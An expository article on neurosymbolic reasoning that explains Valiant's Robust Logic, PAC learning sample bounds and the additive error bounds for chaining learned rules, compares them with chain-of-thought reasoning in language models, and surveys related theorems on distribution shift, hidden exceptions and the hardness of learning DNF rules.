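# Neurosymbolic reasoning: learned rules with soundness guarantees, compared with reasoning by language models

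## Learned rules, chained inference and soundness

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn statistical patterns from data, with explicit symbols and rules for using them. Researchers in the field want systems that learn from experience and let people check that their conclusions follow from what they have learned. Some of these systems learn the rules from data and then apply them in sequence. For a few, a theorem limits how often the final conclusion is wrong. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also combine many separately learned pieces of knowledge to answer a question, but they do so in ordinary text, without explicit rules. Researchers don't yet know how useful such a theorem is outside the conditions it assumes, or how much a system loses in practice by reasoning without one.

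Leslie Valiant's *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) illustrates this kind of reasoning with the question of whether Aristotle owned a coffee-making machine. Most people can answer it, and most language models now can too, although nobody trains either on this topic. The answer follows from facts learned separately: Aristotle lived in the fourth century BC, coffee machines are a modern invention, and people own only what exists in their lifetime. Valiant presumes that people and language models both reach the answer by chaining, which means using the conclusion of one inference step as an input to the next.

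*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 2,780 yes-or-no questions of this sort, whose wording does not spell out the steps needed. Annotators wrote the steps down. For example, they broke the question of whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery into four steps: what kind of battery the car uses, what that battery is made of, at what temperature that material melts, and whether a microwave gets that hot. The questions need about 2.93 steps on average, according to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023). People answered 87 percent of them correctly, and the best system that Geva and colleagues tried reached about 66 percent, though that figure is now out of date. The written-out steps remain useful because they show where errors can arise. In the battery example, each step after the first relies on the previous answer, so an error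 in one step carries into the next.

### Scenes, rules and grounding

To prove anything about chaining, one needs a precise account of what goes into a step. Valiant supplies one in Robust Logic, a system for reasoning with learned rules that dates from 2000. It starts from a scene, a description of one situation as a set of objects and the relations that hold among them. Suppose that in some story Bob insults Joe, and Sue, who is fond of Joe, later takes revenge. The scene then consists of three objects, x for Bob, y for Joe and z for Sue, and of the relations between them:

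Likes(z, y) & Insulted(x, y) & Revenges(z, x)

A rule is a learned statement that some facts about a situation determine or predict another fact. From many scenes like this one a system might learn

for all x and z: [there is a y such that Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y)] ⇒ Revenges(z, x)

In words, if x insulted someone z likes, z will take revenge on x. The arrow is the "if … then" of ordinary logic, which makes no prediction when its condition fails. Robust Logic replaces it with an approximate equivalence, so a rule counts as wrong both when it predicts revenge that doesn't happen and when it fails to predict revenge that does. The left-hand side therefore usually needs several conditions joined by "or", since people also take revenge for reasons other than insults to their friends.

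To chain rules, Robust Logic keeps the scene in what Valiant calls a Mind's Eye, by analogy with human working memory, and updates it at each inference step. If a text mentions the insult and the friendship but not the revenge, the rule adds Revenges(z, x) to the scene. Another learned rule, perhaps about who leaves town after an act of revenge, can then use that addition as if it had been in the text. Together, the rules and scenes make up a symbolic world model, which is an explicit description, in rules, logic or program code, of how a world is arranged or how it changes.

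Before a neurosymbolic system can reason about a scene, it has to turn raw input, such as "Joe" in a sentence or a patch of red pixels in a photograph, into symbols. This step is called grounding, and in most neurosymbolic systems a neural network does it while a separate symbolic part does the inference. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe how grounding can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a self-driving car has a correct rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns to detect both from dashcam images, but the only feedback in training is whether the decision to stop or go was right. Since either symbol leads to stopping, the network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights too, and every decision in training will still be correct. The designers then add an exception that lets the car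 proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. In an emergency, the network labels a pedestrian as a red light and detects no pedestrian, so the car drives on. Marconato and colleagues call such a wrong grounding a reasoning shortcut. Both rules are reasonable and each inference is correct, so no guarantee about the inference alone could have prevented the accident.

### Two meanings of a sound conclusion

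Logicians have an exact word for flawless inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* entry explains soundness as the property of a deductive system in which no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Its counterpart is completeness, which holds when the system can derive every valid argument. The two come apart easily: a system that never concludes anything is perfectly sound and quite useless. (Philosophers also apply the word to single arguments. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Here soundness is a property of the system.)

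Classical soundness is of limited help with learned rules because it guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true, and learned rules are not strictly true. For example, the rule that people respond when a friend is insulted fails when they let the matter drop. If a premise sometimes fails, classical soundness does not limit how often the conclusion is false.

Valiant therefore works with a probabilistic kind of soundness, in which guarantees on the parts yield a weaker guarantee on the conclusion. If each rule is 90 percent accurate, Valiant suggests, some lower bound such as 80 percent will hold for the chained conclusion. That figure matches the worst case for two rules, where each errs on a tenth of scenes and the errors fall on different scenes, leaving 80 percent where both rules are right. By the same arithmetic, ten rules at 90 percent guarantee nothing, and keeping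 80 percent over ten rules requires each to be right 98 percent of the time. The later rule must also be accurate on scenes that the earlier one has altered, so Valiant assumes "some stability on the probability distribution". The soundness theorem for Robust Logic makes both the bound and this condition exact.

### PAC learning

The 90 percent figure needs a justification. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) set out the theory now called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means that the learned rule errs on at most a small share ε of new cases. "Probably" means that the learner fails to find such a rule with at most a small probability δ, which allows for an unlucky set of training examples.

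Valiant explained the idea with an urn holding a very large number of marbles of S different types, in unknown proportions. The task is to find out which types it contains by drawing marbles at random. No sample of reasonable size is certain to include every type. But if h is 100, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to be more than 99 percent sure that the unseen types make up less than 1 percent of the urn. For ten types, that is about 2,920 draws, whatever the proportions. The sample may miss rare types, but this does little harm because they seldom turn up in later draws either.

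The same reasoning gives a bound on how many examples a learner needs. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, proves it in a few lines. A learner has N candidate rules and picks one that agrees with all m training examples. Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad candidate gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most N·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives

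m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ))

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so the learner can consider an enormous number of rules. The textbook considers conjunctions over 30 yes-or-no properties, where a rule can require each property to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. There are 3^30 + 1 of these rules, about 206 trillion. If a rule fits 752 examples, its error is at most 5 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

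The bound is low because the learner considers only conjunctions. If it may choose any yes-or-no function of the 30 properties, the bound rises to about 14.9 billion examples. Only about 1.07 billion different cases exist, so the learner might as well look up every case. A PAC guarantee thus depends on ruling out most conceivable rules in advance, and it is only as good as the assumption that a suitable rule is among those left. When none of the candidates is perfect, more examples are needed. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln N + ln(2/δ)) as the number that keeps every candidate's true error within ε of its error on the sample. For the 30 properties, that is roughly 7,650 examples instead of 752.

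The guarantee assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. The result is general because it requires no knowledge of that source, but the bound no longer applies under distribution shift, when new cases come from a different one. The guarantee also concerns only the average case, so a rule with 5 percent error may make all its errors in one uncommon kind of situation and be wrong there every time.

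In 1984 Valiant suspected that a machine can learn only a severely limited range of concepts in this way with a feasible amount of computation. If so, he argued, a machine would have to build complicated concepts from simple ones, and a good teacher would have to identify, name and order the intermediate steps, much as a programmer does. Chaining learned rules is a natural extension of this idea.

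### Language models and the spectrum of reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), rather than to learn a series of named concepts. It produces an answer by adding one predicted token after another. Valiant considers this training principled because developers train and test the model on the same task, prediction, as PAC learning requires. That justifies trusting the model to write fluent prose, but the training gives no comparable grounds for trusting that the content is true.

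Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. In the coffee machine example, the model might write a sentence about Aristotle's dates, another about the history of coffee, and then the conclusion. Valiant observes that this is also chaining, but on pieces of text. Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and no separate mechanism checks that a sentence follows from the ones before it.

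A neurosymbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit symbols and rules for using them. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) arrange AI systems along four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The reasoning scale runs from implicit to formal. At the implicit end, a network reaches conclusions through similarities among its internal representations, and the paper describes the chain-of-thought reasoning of language models as informal and latent. At the formal end, a program derives consequences by fixed rules of logic. Chiatti and colleagues place DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, two systems that combine neural networks with logic, between these ends, along with language models that write Python code and have an interpreter run it.

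The assurances scale runs alongside, from components trained with no stated requirements, which must be validated from outside, through systems that treat requirements as constraints during training, to systems whose design rules out violations. The two scales often move together. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, a neural network proposes proof steps for reasons nobody can inspect, and the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But making rules explicit does not in itself provide assurance. Chiatti and colleagues compare two ways of predicting missing links in a knowledge graph, a store of entities and the relations between them. One turns the entities into vectors and looks for geometric patterns; the other, used in systems such as AnyBURL, learns explicit rules and applies them. The rules are far easier for a person to read, yet for both methods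 the paper reports only soft assurances that a newly predicted link is correct, unless a further check removes predictions that conflict with known constraints. Even that check would catch only errors that violate a constraint.

Language models with tools are an awkward intermediate case. The interpreter runs the code correctly, but the model may call the wrong tool or misread the result, and an early mistake can carry through the later steps. Chiatti and colleagues offer their scales as a qualitative guide, without measurements, so placing a system on them requires judgment.

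### Three grounds for trust

People might trust a reasoning system because its design method provides a guarantee, because it succeeds on live tests, or because it fits the examples already given. The PAC bound shows how much these reasons differ in strength.

If a system is finished before anyone draws the cases for a live test, there is only one candidate, so N is 1 and ln N is zero. By the bound, a system that then gets 93 fresh random cases right has an error rate of at most 5 percent at 99 percent confidence, however it works inside. A good fit to examples already given is much weaker evidence, because the builder may have searched through trillions of rules to find one that fits, and the term ln N accounts for that search. A table that only stores the examples fits them perfectly but can't predict new cases. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis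 Dimension*, showed that a good fit can be trusted when the rule that explains the data is sufficiently more compact than the data.

Even when live tests are easy to run, a guarantee from the design is useful because errors can be rare and rules can be chained. Showing by testing alone, with 99% confidence, that a system fails at most once in a million cases takes about 4.6 million cases without a failure. Chaining adds too many combinations to test individually, since a thousand learned rules form a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Valiant argues that, with enough effort, people can assemble training data for a language model on any specific task, but apparently only one task at a time, whereas reasoning matters most in situations unlike any met before. *Knowledge Infusion* (Valiant, 2008) observed that the interactions among uncertain pieces of knowledge are even more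 uncertain than the pieces themselves. It argued for learning rules so that the bound on errors in later reasoning shrinks as more effort goes into learning.

Theorems, experiments and records of use therefore support different conclusions. A theorem establishes what must happen for every combination of rules it covers if its assumptions hold, but it is not evidence that they hold in a hospital or on a road. An experiment on new cases measures how a system performed on cases from one source, whether or not anybody can explain the result. Applying that result to other sources requires a further argument. Records of a system in use are valuable because they come from the conditions people care about. But they are often closer to a good fit with examples already given than to a test on new cases, because companies deploy the systems that looked best, users choose what to ask, and many errors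 go unreported.

Valiant finds that language models lack the guarantee that comes from design. The 2026 paper states that "no known analogs apply to current LLM practice" for the soundness arguments about chaining learned rules, because language models chain segments of text directly. This claim is about what theorists have proved, and a language model could reason very well without any such theorem. Valiant also judges that language models' reasoning often makes sense but lacks reliability, which is a claim about performance that tests must settle. Theorists have also proved results about neural networks that reason in text, and whether any of these results counts as an analogue depends on what it assumes and which errors it bounds.

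The theorem applies to Robust Logic as a mathematical system, and Valiant proposes something looser for use with language models, which makes the comparison less one-sided. A program would first tag the relations in a text, for example marking "Bob" as the one who insults and "Joe" as the one insulted. A standard network would then learn to predict such tags. The paper proves that rules of the required form can be learned from text tagged in this way, but it does not prove that the network learns them. Valiant calls the design a heuristic, partial realization of Robust Logic that needs experiments to validate it.

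## Theorems: chaining learned rules in Robust Logic

Valiant proposed Robust Logic, which predates large language models, to remedy the weaknesses of hand-written rules. He introduced it to theoretical computer scientists in *Robust Logics* (1999), and published a journal version, *Robust logics*, in 2000. The journal version opens with a program that has to learn from examples whether an assembly of wooden blocks is an arch. The program can already recognize simple relations, such as one block lying on top of another, and must find a combination of them that identifies arches. Logic is attractive for this task because its statements have clear meanings and its proof procedures are sound. But Valiant argued that large systems written in logic are brittle, because outside fields such as mathematics nobody can guarantee that the whole system uses each name consistently. One programmer might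 apply "above" to blocks that touch while another does not, and a proof that combines their rules could reach a false conclusion even if every step is valid. Robust Logic instead learns every rule from observed scenes, so that the rules agree approximately with the world and therefore with each other.

### From scenes to training examples

Scenes in this system are small. In *A Neuroidal Architecture for Cognitive Computation*, a forerunner of Robust Logic, Valiant (1998) suggested a working memory of about ten objects. The objects are placeholders inside the system, and a name is a property of a placeholder, so Shakespeare(a) means that object a has the attributes of Shakespeare. In the story of Bob, Joe and Sue, the scene therefore also contains Bob(x), Joe(y) and Sue(z), and a rule about x, y and z applies to any three people whose relations fit the rule.

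Before learning starts, the designer chooses schemas, which are patterns for the conditions that a rule may use. Valiant lists six examples in the 2026 paper. The simplest is a property of one object, B(x). Another is "there is a y such that B(x, y) & C(y)", which might become "x insulted someone famous". The condition in the revenge rule, that x insulted someone whom z likes, fits a schema in which two relations share an object. The learner fills in the schemas with the relations it has and looks for a function f of the resulting conditions that predicts the target:

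f(condition 1, condition 2, …) ≈ Revenges(z, x)

The wavy sign stands for the approximate equivalence. Each scene now supplies ordinary rows of yes-or-no values. For the story of Bob, Joe and Sue, with just two candidate conditions, the rows are:

| x | z | x insulted someone z likes | x insulted someone | z takes revenge on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Sue | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | Joe | no | yes | no |
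| the four other pairs | | no | no | no |

Here "x insulted someone z likes" matches the last column exactly, while "x insulted someone" wrongly predicts that Joe takes revenge too. Over many stories the learner might find that neither condition is enough and combine several. Since the rows contain no objects and no phrases like "there is a y", any PAC learner for yes-or-no data can find f. Valiant's result, as Cheng (2018) restates it in *AI Reasoning Systems*, is that if a learner can find functions of this kind from L examples, it can find the rules from L scenes. Cheng remarks that the proof "borders on tautological", because the error of the rule is the error of f.

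Each scene counts as one example, however many rows it has, because rows from the same story depend on each other. Counting is harder when all the data come from one large network instead of many separate stories. The bounds in *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains* (2018) depend on n/k, rounded down, where n is the number of objects in the network and k is the number of objects in each pattern. A social network of 10,000 people contains about 167 billion groups of three, but counts as only 3,333 independent examples by this measure.

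A typical choice for f is a linear threshold function. Each condition has a weight, and the rule predicts revenge if the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least some threshold. For some classes of functions, Valiant noted in 1998, a learner can tolerate very large numbers of irrelevant conditions without doing worse. Finding new compound conditions is another matter, and Valiant knew of no generally effective method for it. The schemas take over that part of the work, so a person has to choose them well. Cheng objects that the structure of the rules "might be the most difficult aspect to learn". (The 2026 recoding for language models does without a fixed list of schemas.)

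### Reasoning by updating a scene

Reasoning starts from a scene in which some facts are unknown. In the procedure that Cheng describes, the system takes each relation in turn, looks up the rules that predict it, and applies them once their inputs are available. If the rules agree, the system writes the result into the scene. If they contradict each other, it leaves the fact unknown. It repeats this for all the relations until nothing changes.

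The revenge rule is an equivalence, so when it adds Revenges(z, x) to a scene, it also adds that nobody else there takes revenge on anybody. On the next pass, the rule about who leaves town can use both the positive and the negative facts.

Valiant's 2000 paper describes a "sound and efficient proof procedure for reasoning about instances", with polynomial bounds on the complexity and accuracy of both learning and deduction. Both parts of Cheng's restatement require each relation in a rule to involve at most a fixed number α of objects.

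For soundness, let ε be the error the user is willing to accept, n the number of objects in the scene, and |S| the number of rules in the system. If each single application of a rule has an error of at most ε/(|S|·n^α), the procedure reaches a wrong conclusion on at most a fraction ε of scenes, and it finishes in polynomial time. The bound includes n^α because the system may apply each rule to that many combinations of objects.

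The procedure is complete in the sense that it reaches a conclusion exactly when some valid sequence of rule applications leads to it. A sequence is valid if its rules do not contradict facts already in the scene. This completeness is relative to the learned rules, so it is much weaker than finding everything that is true. For example, a system with no rule about who leaves town is still complete in this sense, even though it will never conclude that anyone leaves.

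### Why the errors add

The bound is easiest to derive for two rules. With all the true facts of each scene filled in, let ε₁ be the share of scenes on which the revenge rule is wrong, and ε₂ the share on which the leaving-town rule is wrong. On a scene where neither rule is wrong, the revenge rule adds a true fact, so the leaving-town rule works from true facts and its conclusion is also true. The chain can therefore fail only on scenes where at least one rule is wrong, and these make up at most ε₁ + ε₂ of the total. Two rules that are each 90 percent accurate give a chain that is at least 80 percent accurate, and k rules with error ε each give an accuracy of at least 1 − kε.

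Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, showed that this argument doesn't depend on how Robust Logic chains its rules. Whenever a conclusion follows from some premises in classical logic, its error is at most the sum of the premises' errors. Juba also showed that, without knowing where the scenes come from, one can't guarantee that all the premises hold on a larger share of scenes than this sum implies. When no premise follows from the others, the proof constructs a source that never produces a scene on which two premises fail. For each premise there is a scene on which it alone fails. The source produces each of these scenes as often as that premise's error allows, and otherwise produces a scene on which all the premises hold.

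The bound soon becomes useless as chains grow longer. With one hundred rules that are each 99 percent accurate, the error rates add up to 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing. A real chain would probably do better. All hundred rules would be right on about 37 percent of scenes if their errors were independent, and on 99 percent if the errors all fell on the same scenes. But knowing each rule's accuracy isn't enough to tell which case applies.

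To guarantee 95 percent accuracy over 100 steps, each rule may err on at most 0.0005 of scenes, or one in 2,000. This limit assumes the worst case, in which the rules' errors add up, but independent errors would give only slightly better accuracy, 95.1 percent. Suppose the learner chooses each rule from 2^1000 candidates and accepts a failure probability δ of 0.0001 per rule, so that the chance of any failure among the hundred is at most 1 percent. By the PAC sample bound, it needs about 1.4 million examples, compared with about 7,000 for a single rule at 90 percent accuracy with δ = 0.01. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 200-fold smaller error, since the stricter δ adds less than 1 percent. The hundred rules can share their examples because, as Valiant pointed out in 2006, a system can learn many concepts from one data set.

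In these figures, a rule is wrong on a scene if it is wrong about any of the objects there. Cheng instead starts from the error of a single application, which requires a stricter target. With ten objects and relations between pairs, each rule has up to 100 applications per scene, so the 95 percent guarantee over 100 rules requires an error of at most five in a million per application.

*Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) illustrates the distinction with squirrels. Under its definition, the rule that all squirrels are gray is 90 percent valid if at least 90 percent of scenes contain no squirrel of another color, which is different from the share of individual squirrels that are gray. If each squirrel independently had a 1 percent chance of being another color, the rule would hold in about 90 percent of scenes with ten squirrels but only 37 percent of scenes with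 a hundred. Keeping scenes small therefore helps with accuracy as well as computing time.

A rule about a rare event can also have a low error rate over all scenes without predicting the event well. If people take revenge in only one scene in 2,000, a rule that never predicts revenge meets the 0.0005 target. Cheng gives a bound for the positive predictions alone. If a rule errs on a share ε of scenes and predicts revenge on a share φ, then at most ε/φ of its predictions of revenge are wrong. With ε at 0.0005, if a rule predicts revenge in 1 percent of scenes, at least 95 percent of those predictions are right. If it predicts revenge in only one scene in 2,000, the bound allows all of them to be wrong.

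### When the updated scenes are unlike the training scenes

The derivation took ε₂ to be the error of the leaving-town rule on scenes with all their true facts. Valiant's stability assumption covers scenes that the system has already updated, and *Simultaneous Learning and Prediction* (Michael, 2014) examines what happens when that assumption fails. Michael works with data tables with missing entries, such as patients' medical records, and with rules that abstain when they lack the information to predict. An outcome is sound for a record if every entry the rules fill in is correct, and complete if no entry remains missing.

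One of Michael's examples shows why the order in which rules are applied matters. A patient's record has seven numbers, and the third and sixth, whose true values are 5 and −7, are missing. One rule computes the third entry as the square root of the fifth plus the square root of the seventh. The fifth is 4 and the seventh is 9, so this rule correctly gives 5. Another rule computes the sixth entry as the third minus half the fifth. If a doctor applies both rules to the original record, the second rule abstains because the third entry is missing. If the doctor fills in the third entry first, the second rule gives 5 − 2 = 3 instead of −7, so the completed record is wrong.

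Whether this can happen often depends on which data the guarantees cover. Michael proves that if each rule has a small error on complete records, the errors add, whatever order the rules are applied in. Applying all the rules repeatedly, up to as many times as there are columns, then fills in at least as much as any other order would. Michael places Valiant's 2000 system in this category. The system can learn all its rules first and chain them later because its learner has guarantees on complete data.

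If the guarantees cover only incomplete records, like those in the training data, the additive bound fails. Michael constructs cases in which one ordering of the rules is wrong on every record, although another ordering stays within the sum of their errors. In these cases, one rule always abstains in training because a value it needs is always missing, so it makes no errors. When another rule correctly supplies that value, the first rule makes a prediction, which is false. Each rule has an error of zero on its own, so the failure does not come from small errors adding up.

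The same could happen in the story about revenge. If no training story states outright that somebody took revenge, the leaving-town rule never applies during training, so any version of it appears to make no errors. Once the revenge rule fills in acts of revenge, the leaving-town rule makes predictions that nobody has tested. Chaining can therefore create a distribution shift even when the new stories come from the same source as the old ones.

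Michael proves that a system can't always avoid this trouble by learning direct rules instead of chaining. A programmer who writes "if you have fever, you are sick" and "if you are sick, visit a doctor" needs both rules to get from the fever to the doctor, but a learner could pick up "if you have fever, visit a doctor" directly from data. Such a shortcut isn't always available. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same number, a third holds their product, and every record hides the product and one of the two equal numbers. A chain copies the visible number into the gap and then multiplies. Direct rules would have to predict 4 from a 2 in the first column alone, and 9 from a 3 in the second alone. Given the 2 and the 3 together, they would predict both 4 and 9, because in Michael's analysis, as in classical logic, new information never cancels a prediction.

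Michael's solution is to alternate between learning and prediction. The algorithm learns a rule for every column, applies all the rules at once to the data, and then learns a new set of rules from the updated records. It repeats this for a chosen number of rounds. Later rules are therefore trained on records that already contain earlier rules' predictions, as the records will when the rules are used. If the algorithm can read the whole table, it can require each rule's error to be below half a record, which means no errors on that table. Michael proves that if the algorithm has only a sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final chain makes errors on at most a fraction ε of records. The result is also complete if the columns form a hierarchy in which each can be defined from those below it, the algorithm runs for enough rounds, and the learner ignores columns higher up.

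Long chains are hard to learn because wrong entries from an early round act as malicious noise in the training data of later rounds, and PAC learners tolerate such noise poorly. Michael's proof therefore requires extreme accuracy at the start. The permitted error in each round is a small number raised to a power that grows exponentially with the number of rounds still to come. For example, if that power doubled with each remaining round and the last of four rounds could err on 1 percent of records, the first could err on only one in 10^16. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of rounds, but Michael left open whether long chains are feasible.

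Completeness is also limited. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee, for all data, that it will be right on slightly more than half of the records and also complete more than a negligible share of them. This holds even if a perfect set of rules exists. To stay sound, a system must sometimes leave facts unknown, and how many depends on what is missing.

Some practical evidence supports matching the training data to the data seen in use. Cheng reports that in a 2008 experiment on news text, adding predicted facts only in training or only in testing gave no notable results.

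### Hidden exceptions and rules outside the schemas

Missing facts can also mislead the learner about a rule's accuracy. A news story is more likely to report an act of revenge than somebody letting an insult pass. If the exceptions to a rule never appear in the data, the data look the same whether the rule always holds or often fails. Ge and Juba prove that no method can then distinguish the two cases, however many examples it has.

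To get around this, Ge and Juba assume bounded concealment, which means that whenever a rule is false in a scene, the visible part of the scene reveals a counterexample with probability at least η. A rule that fails on more than a share ε of scenes then fails visibly on at least a share ηε of all scenes. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/η, so if only one failure in ten is visible, the 1.4 million examples become 14 million. Ge and Juba also prove a lower bound on the number of examples that grows in proportion to 1/(ηε), so a better algorithm can't avoid this increase. η is hard to estimate from the incomplete data alone, because doing so would require counting the hidden exceptions.

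Under this condition, Ge and Juba extend the additive guarantee to proofs about all objects in a domain, even an infinite one. Their algorithm starts from a question and learns only the rules that a proof of the answer needs. It returns the proof together with the learned premises, so a person can check the logic separately from the statistics. The rules are ordinary universal statements rather than Valiant's approximate equivalences, which makes them easier to learn but yields fewer negative conclusions.

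More data cannot help if the schemas cannot express a good rule. Suppose that in one scene in a hundred, somebody takes revenge for a reason that none of the conditions captures, and the rule has no other way to predict it. The best available rule then errs on at least 1 percent of scenes, and with a hundred such rules the error bound again guarantees nothing. Testing on fresh scenes can reveal this defect, because the learner will miss its target, but fixing it requires new schemas or relations.

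### The dispute with classical logic and Bayesian models

Valiant objected that classical logic breaks down when its premises are slightly wrong or inconsistent. Juba's result shows that the rules of inference do not cause this brittleness, because the error rate of a classically valid conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' error rates. The risk depends on where the premises come from and whether anyone has measured how often they fail. A Robust Logic proof could therefore use a hand-written rule with a known error rate just as it could a learned one, and a learned rule whose error rate is unknown would be as risky as an untested hand-written rule.

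Bayesian models deal with uncertainty by assigning probabilities to combinations of facts, so they have to describe how pieces of knowledge interact, which Valiant considers even more uncertain than the pieces themselves. A full distribution over ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 separate numbers. In practice, modelers reduce this number by assuming that many of the facts are independent given certain others. If those assumptions are wrong, the computed probabilities can be wrong by an amount that can't be determined from the model itself. The additive bound requires no assumption about how the errors of different rules are related.

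Markov Logic and Bayesian Logic Programming, two established ways of combining probability with logic, aim to model the distribution that the data come from. Juba also argues that this generally takes much more data and computation than answering a single question about the distribution.

Juba grants that probabilistic systems are much more versatile and can handle tasks that the PAC approach does not, such as estimating the distribution itself. This versatility also matters for chains. For a chain of one hundred rules, each 99 percent accurate, the additive bound gives no information, but a model that correctly captures how the errors overlap could distinguish a chain that is right 37 percent of the time from one that is right 99 percent of the time. Robust Logic uses no information about how errors interact, which keeps it from being wrong about the interactions but wastes good information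 when it exists.

Reasoning with probabilities also doesn't require a full distribution. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* derives exact error bounds for System P, a set of inference rules for statements of the form "if A, then normally B". The error of such a statement is the share of A cases in which B fails. When "if A, then normally B" and "if A, then normally C" have errors ε₁ and ε₂, "if A, then normally B and C" has an error of at most ε₁ + ε₂, which is the additive bound again. Other rules have different error bounds. For example, if 90 percent of A cases are B and 90 percent are C, then at least 88.9 percent of the cases that are both A and B are C. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013) similarly gives each inference a factor by which it can multiply the error, which shows how fast errors can grow along a chain. Probabilistic logic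 can therefore also control errors in chained reasoning, without assuming independence.

The guarantees also cover different sets of cases. Suppose that people take revenge in 90 percent of the cases in which someone insults their friend, and that they then leave town in 90 percent of those cases of revenge. Multiplying the two rates shows that the chain holds in at least 81 percent of the cases with an insult, however rare insults are. Robust Logic's 80 percent applies to all scenes, including the many without an insult, where the rules rarely apply. The conditional guarantee is more useful to a user who asks only about insults.

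It is also harder to obtain, because the bounds for System P take the probabilities of the premises as given, and a learner has to learn them from data. If insults of this kind occur in one scene in a hundred, the learner needs about a hundred times as many scenes to collect the same number of relevant cases. Robust Logic needs the same increase in data when its user wants it to be right about revenge in particular. If a rule predicts revenge in 1 percent of scenes, Cheng's bound on positive predictions guarantees that 90 percent of those predictions are correct only when the rule's overall error is at most 0.001.

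## Theorems: the cost of learning and using rules

The additive bound applies to rules whose error rates are already under control. To use it, a system has to find such rules in the data and then find a chain of them that answers the question, and either search can take too long. Computer scientists usually call a method feasible if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Learning is feasible for short rules without exceptions. It appears not to be feasible for rules with exceptions, which include most useful rules, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a guarantee without learning the rules in the ordinary way.

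### Rules with exceptions

Many rules have the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or …", which logicians call disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Each bracket is a term, and in a k-DNF no term has more than k conditions. For any fixed k, a simple elimination method learns these rules. *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples* (Juba, 2016) applies it to a car that won't start. The learner begins with every possible term, joined by "or", and deletes each one that was true in a situation where the fault did not occur. "The key is turned and the tank is empty" remains, because the engine never runs with an empty tank. The amount of computation depends on the number of terms. With 1,000 yes-or-no properties, there are about 2 million terms of at most two conditions, but about 670 billion of at most four.

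The method also relies on rules without exceptions, since it deletes a term after a single counterexample. A more tolerant version deletes a term only if it fails in more than a small share of examples. But this version doesn't identify which terms belong to the best rule, so it may keep all of them, and their exceptions add up. In Juba's example, turning the key fails to start the engine about 0.1 percent of the time, and there are about 100 possible terms, so the method can only guarantee an error rate of at most about 10 percent.

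Agnostic learning is the task of finding a rule nearly as good as the best available one when none is perfect. This is hard even for rules with a single term. Juba cites a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and colleagues showing that a feasible agnostic learner for single terms would yield a feasible learner for DNF rules of any shape. Suppose a DNF rule has 100 terms and is true in half of all cases. At least one of its terms must be true in at least 0.5 percent of cases. That term agrees with the whole rule in at least 50.5 percent of cases, slightly better than a coin toss. An agnostic learner would find a term about as good, and a technique called boosting can combine many such weak predictors into an accurate one.

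Valiant asked in 1984 whether DNF rules are learnable. The question is still open, but the evidence suggests that they are not. If the learner must state its answer as a DNF, no polynomial-time method exists unless NP = RP, which would be nearly as surprising as P = NP, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). If the learner may answer in any form, the evidence is less direct. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) names three unproved assumptions, each of which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF rules from every source of data. One of them concerns puzzles with many switches, in which each constraint requires at least one of k switches to be in the position it specifies for that switch. When there are enough random constraints, no setting of the switches satisfies them all, but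 proving this seems to take more than polynomial time. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) still builds on a version of this assumption.

Such assumptions can turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that solving the version with three switches per constraint takes exponential time in the worst case. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reported that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof verified in Lean. The assumption behind the hardness of DNF requires only that random puzzles take more than polynomial time, so a method that beats exponential time without reaching polynomial time does not contradict it. But the survey also describes a hardness result for decision trees that assumes SAT, the general form of these puzzles, takes exponential time, and that result may now need a different assumption.

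One could also require the learner to work only for some sources of data. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) notes that fast DNF learners exist for product distributions, in which the properties are independent. These learners are of little use for scenes, where liking someone and taking revenge for them are related, because the rules are meant to capture such relations.

### Answering from examples without writing rules down

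Juba proposed implicit learning, in which a system skips the hard step of finding rules and answers a question directly from examples. Someone who wants to know whether most birds in an aviary can fly, for example, may have no use for a list of rules about birds. The system is guaranteed to do about as well as if it had first learned the relevant rules.

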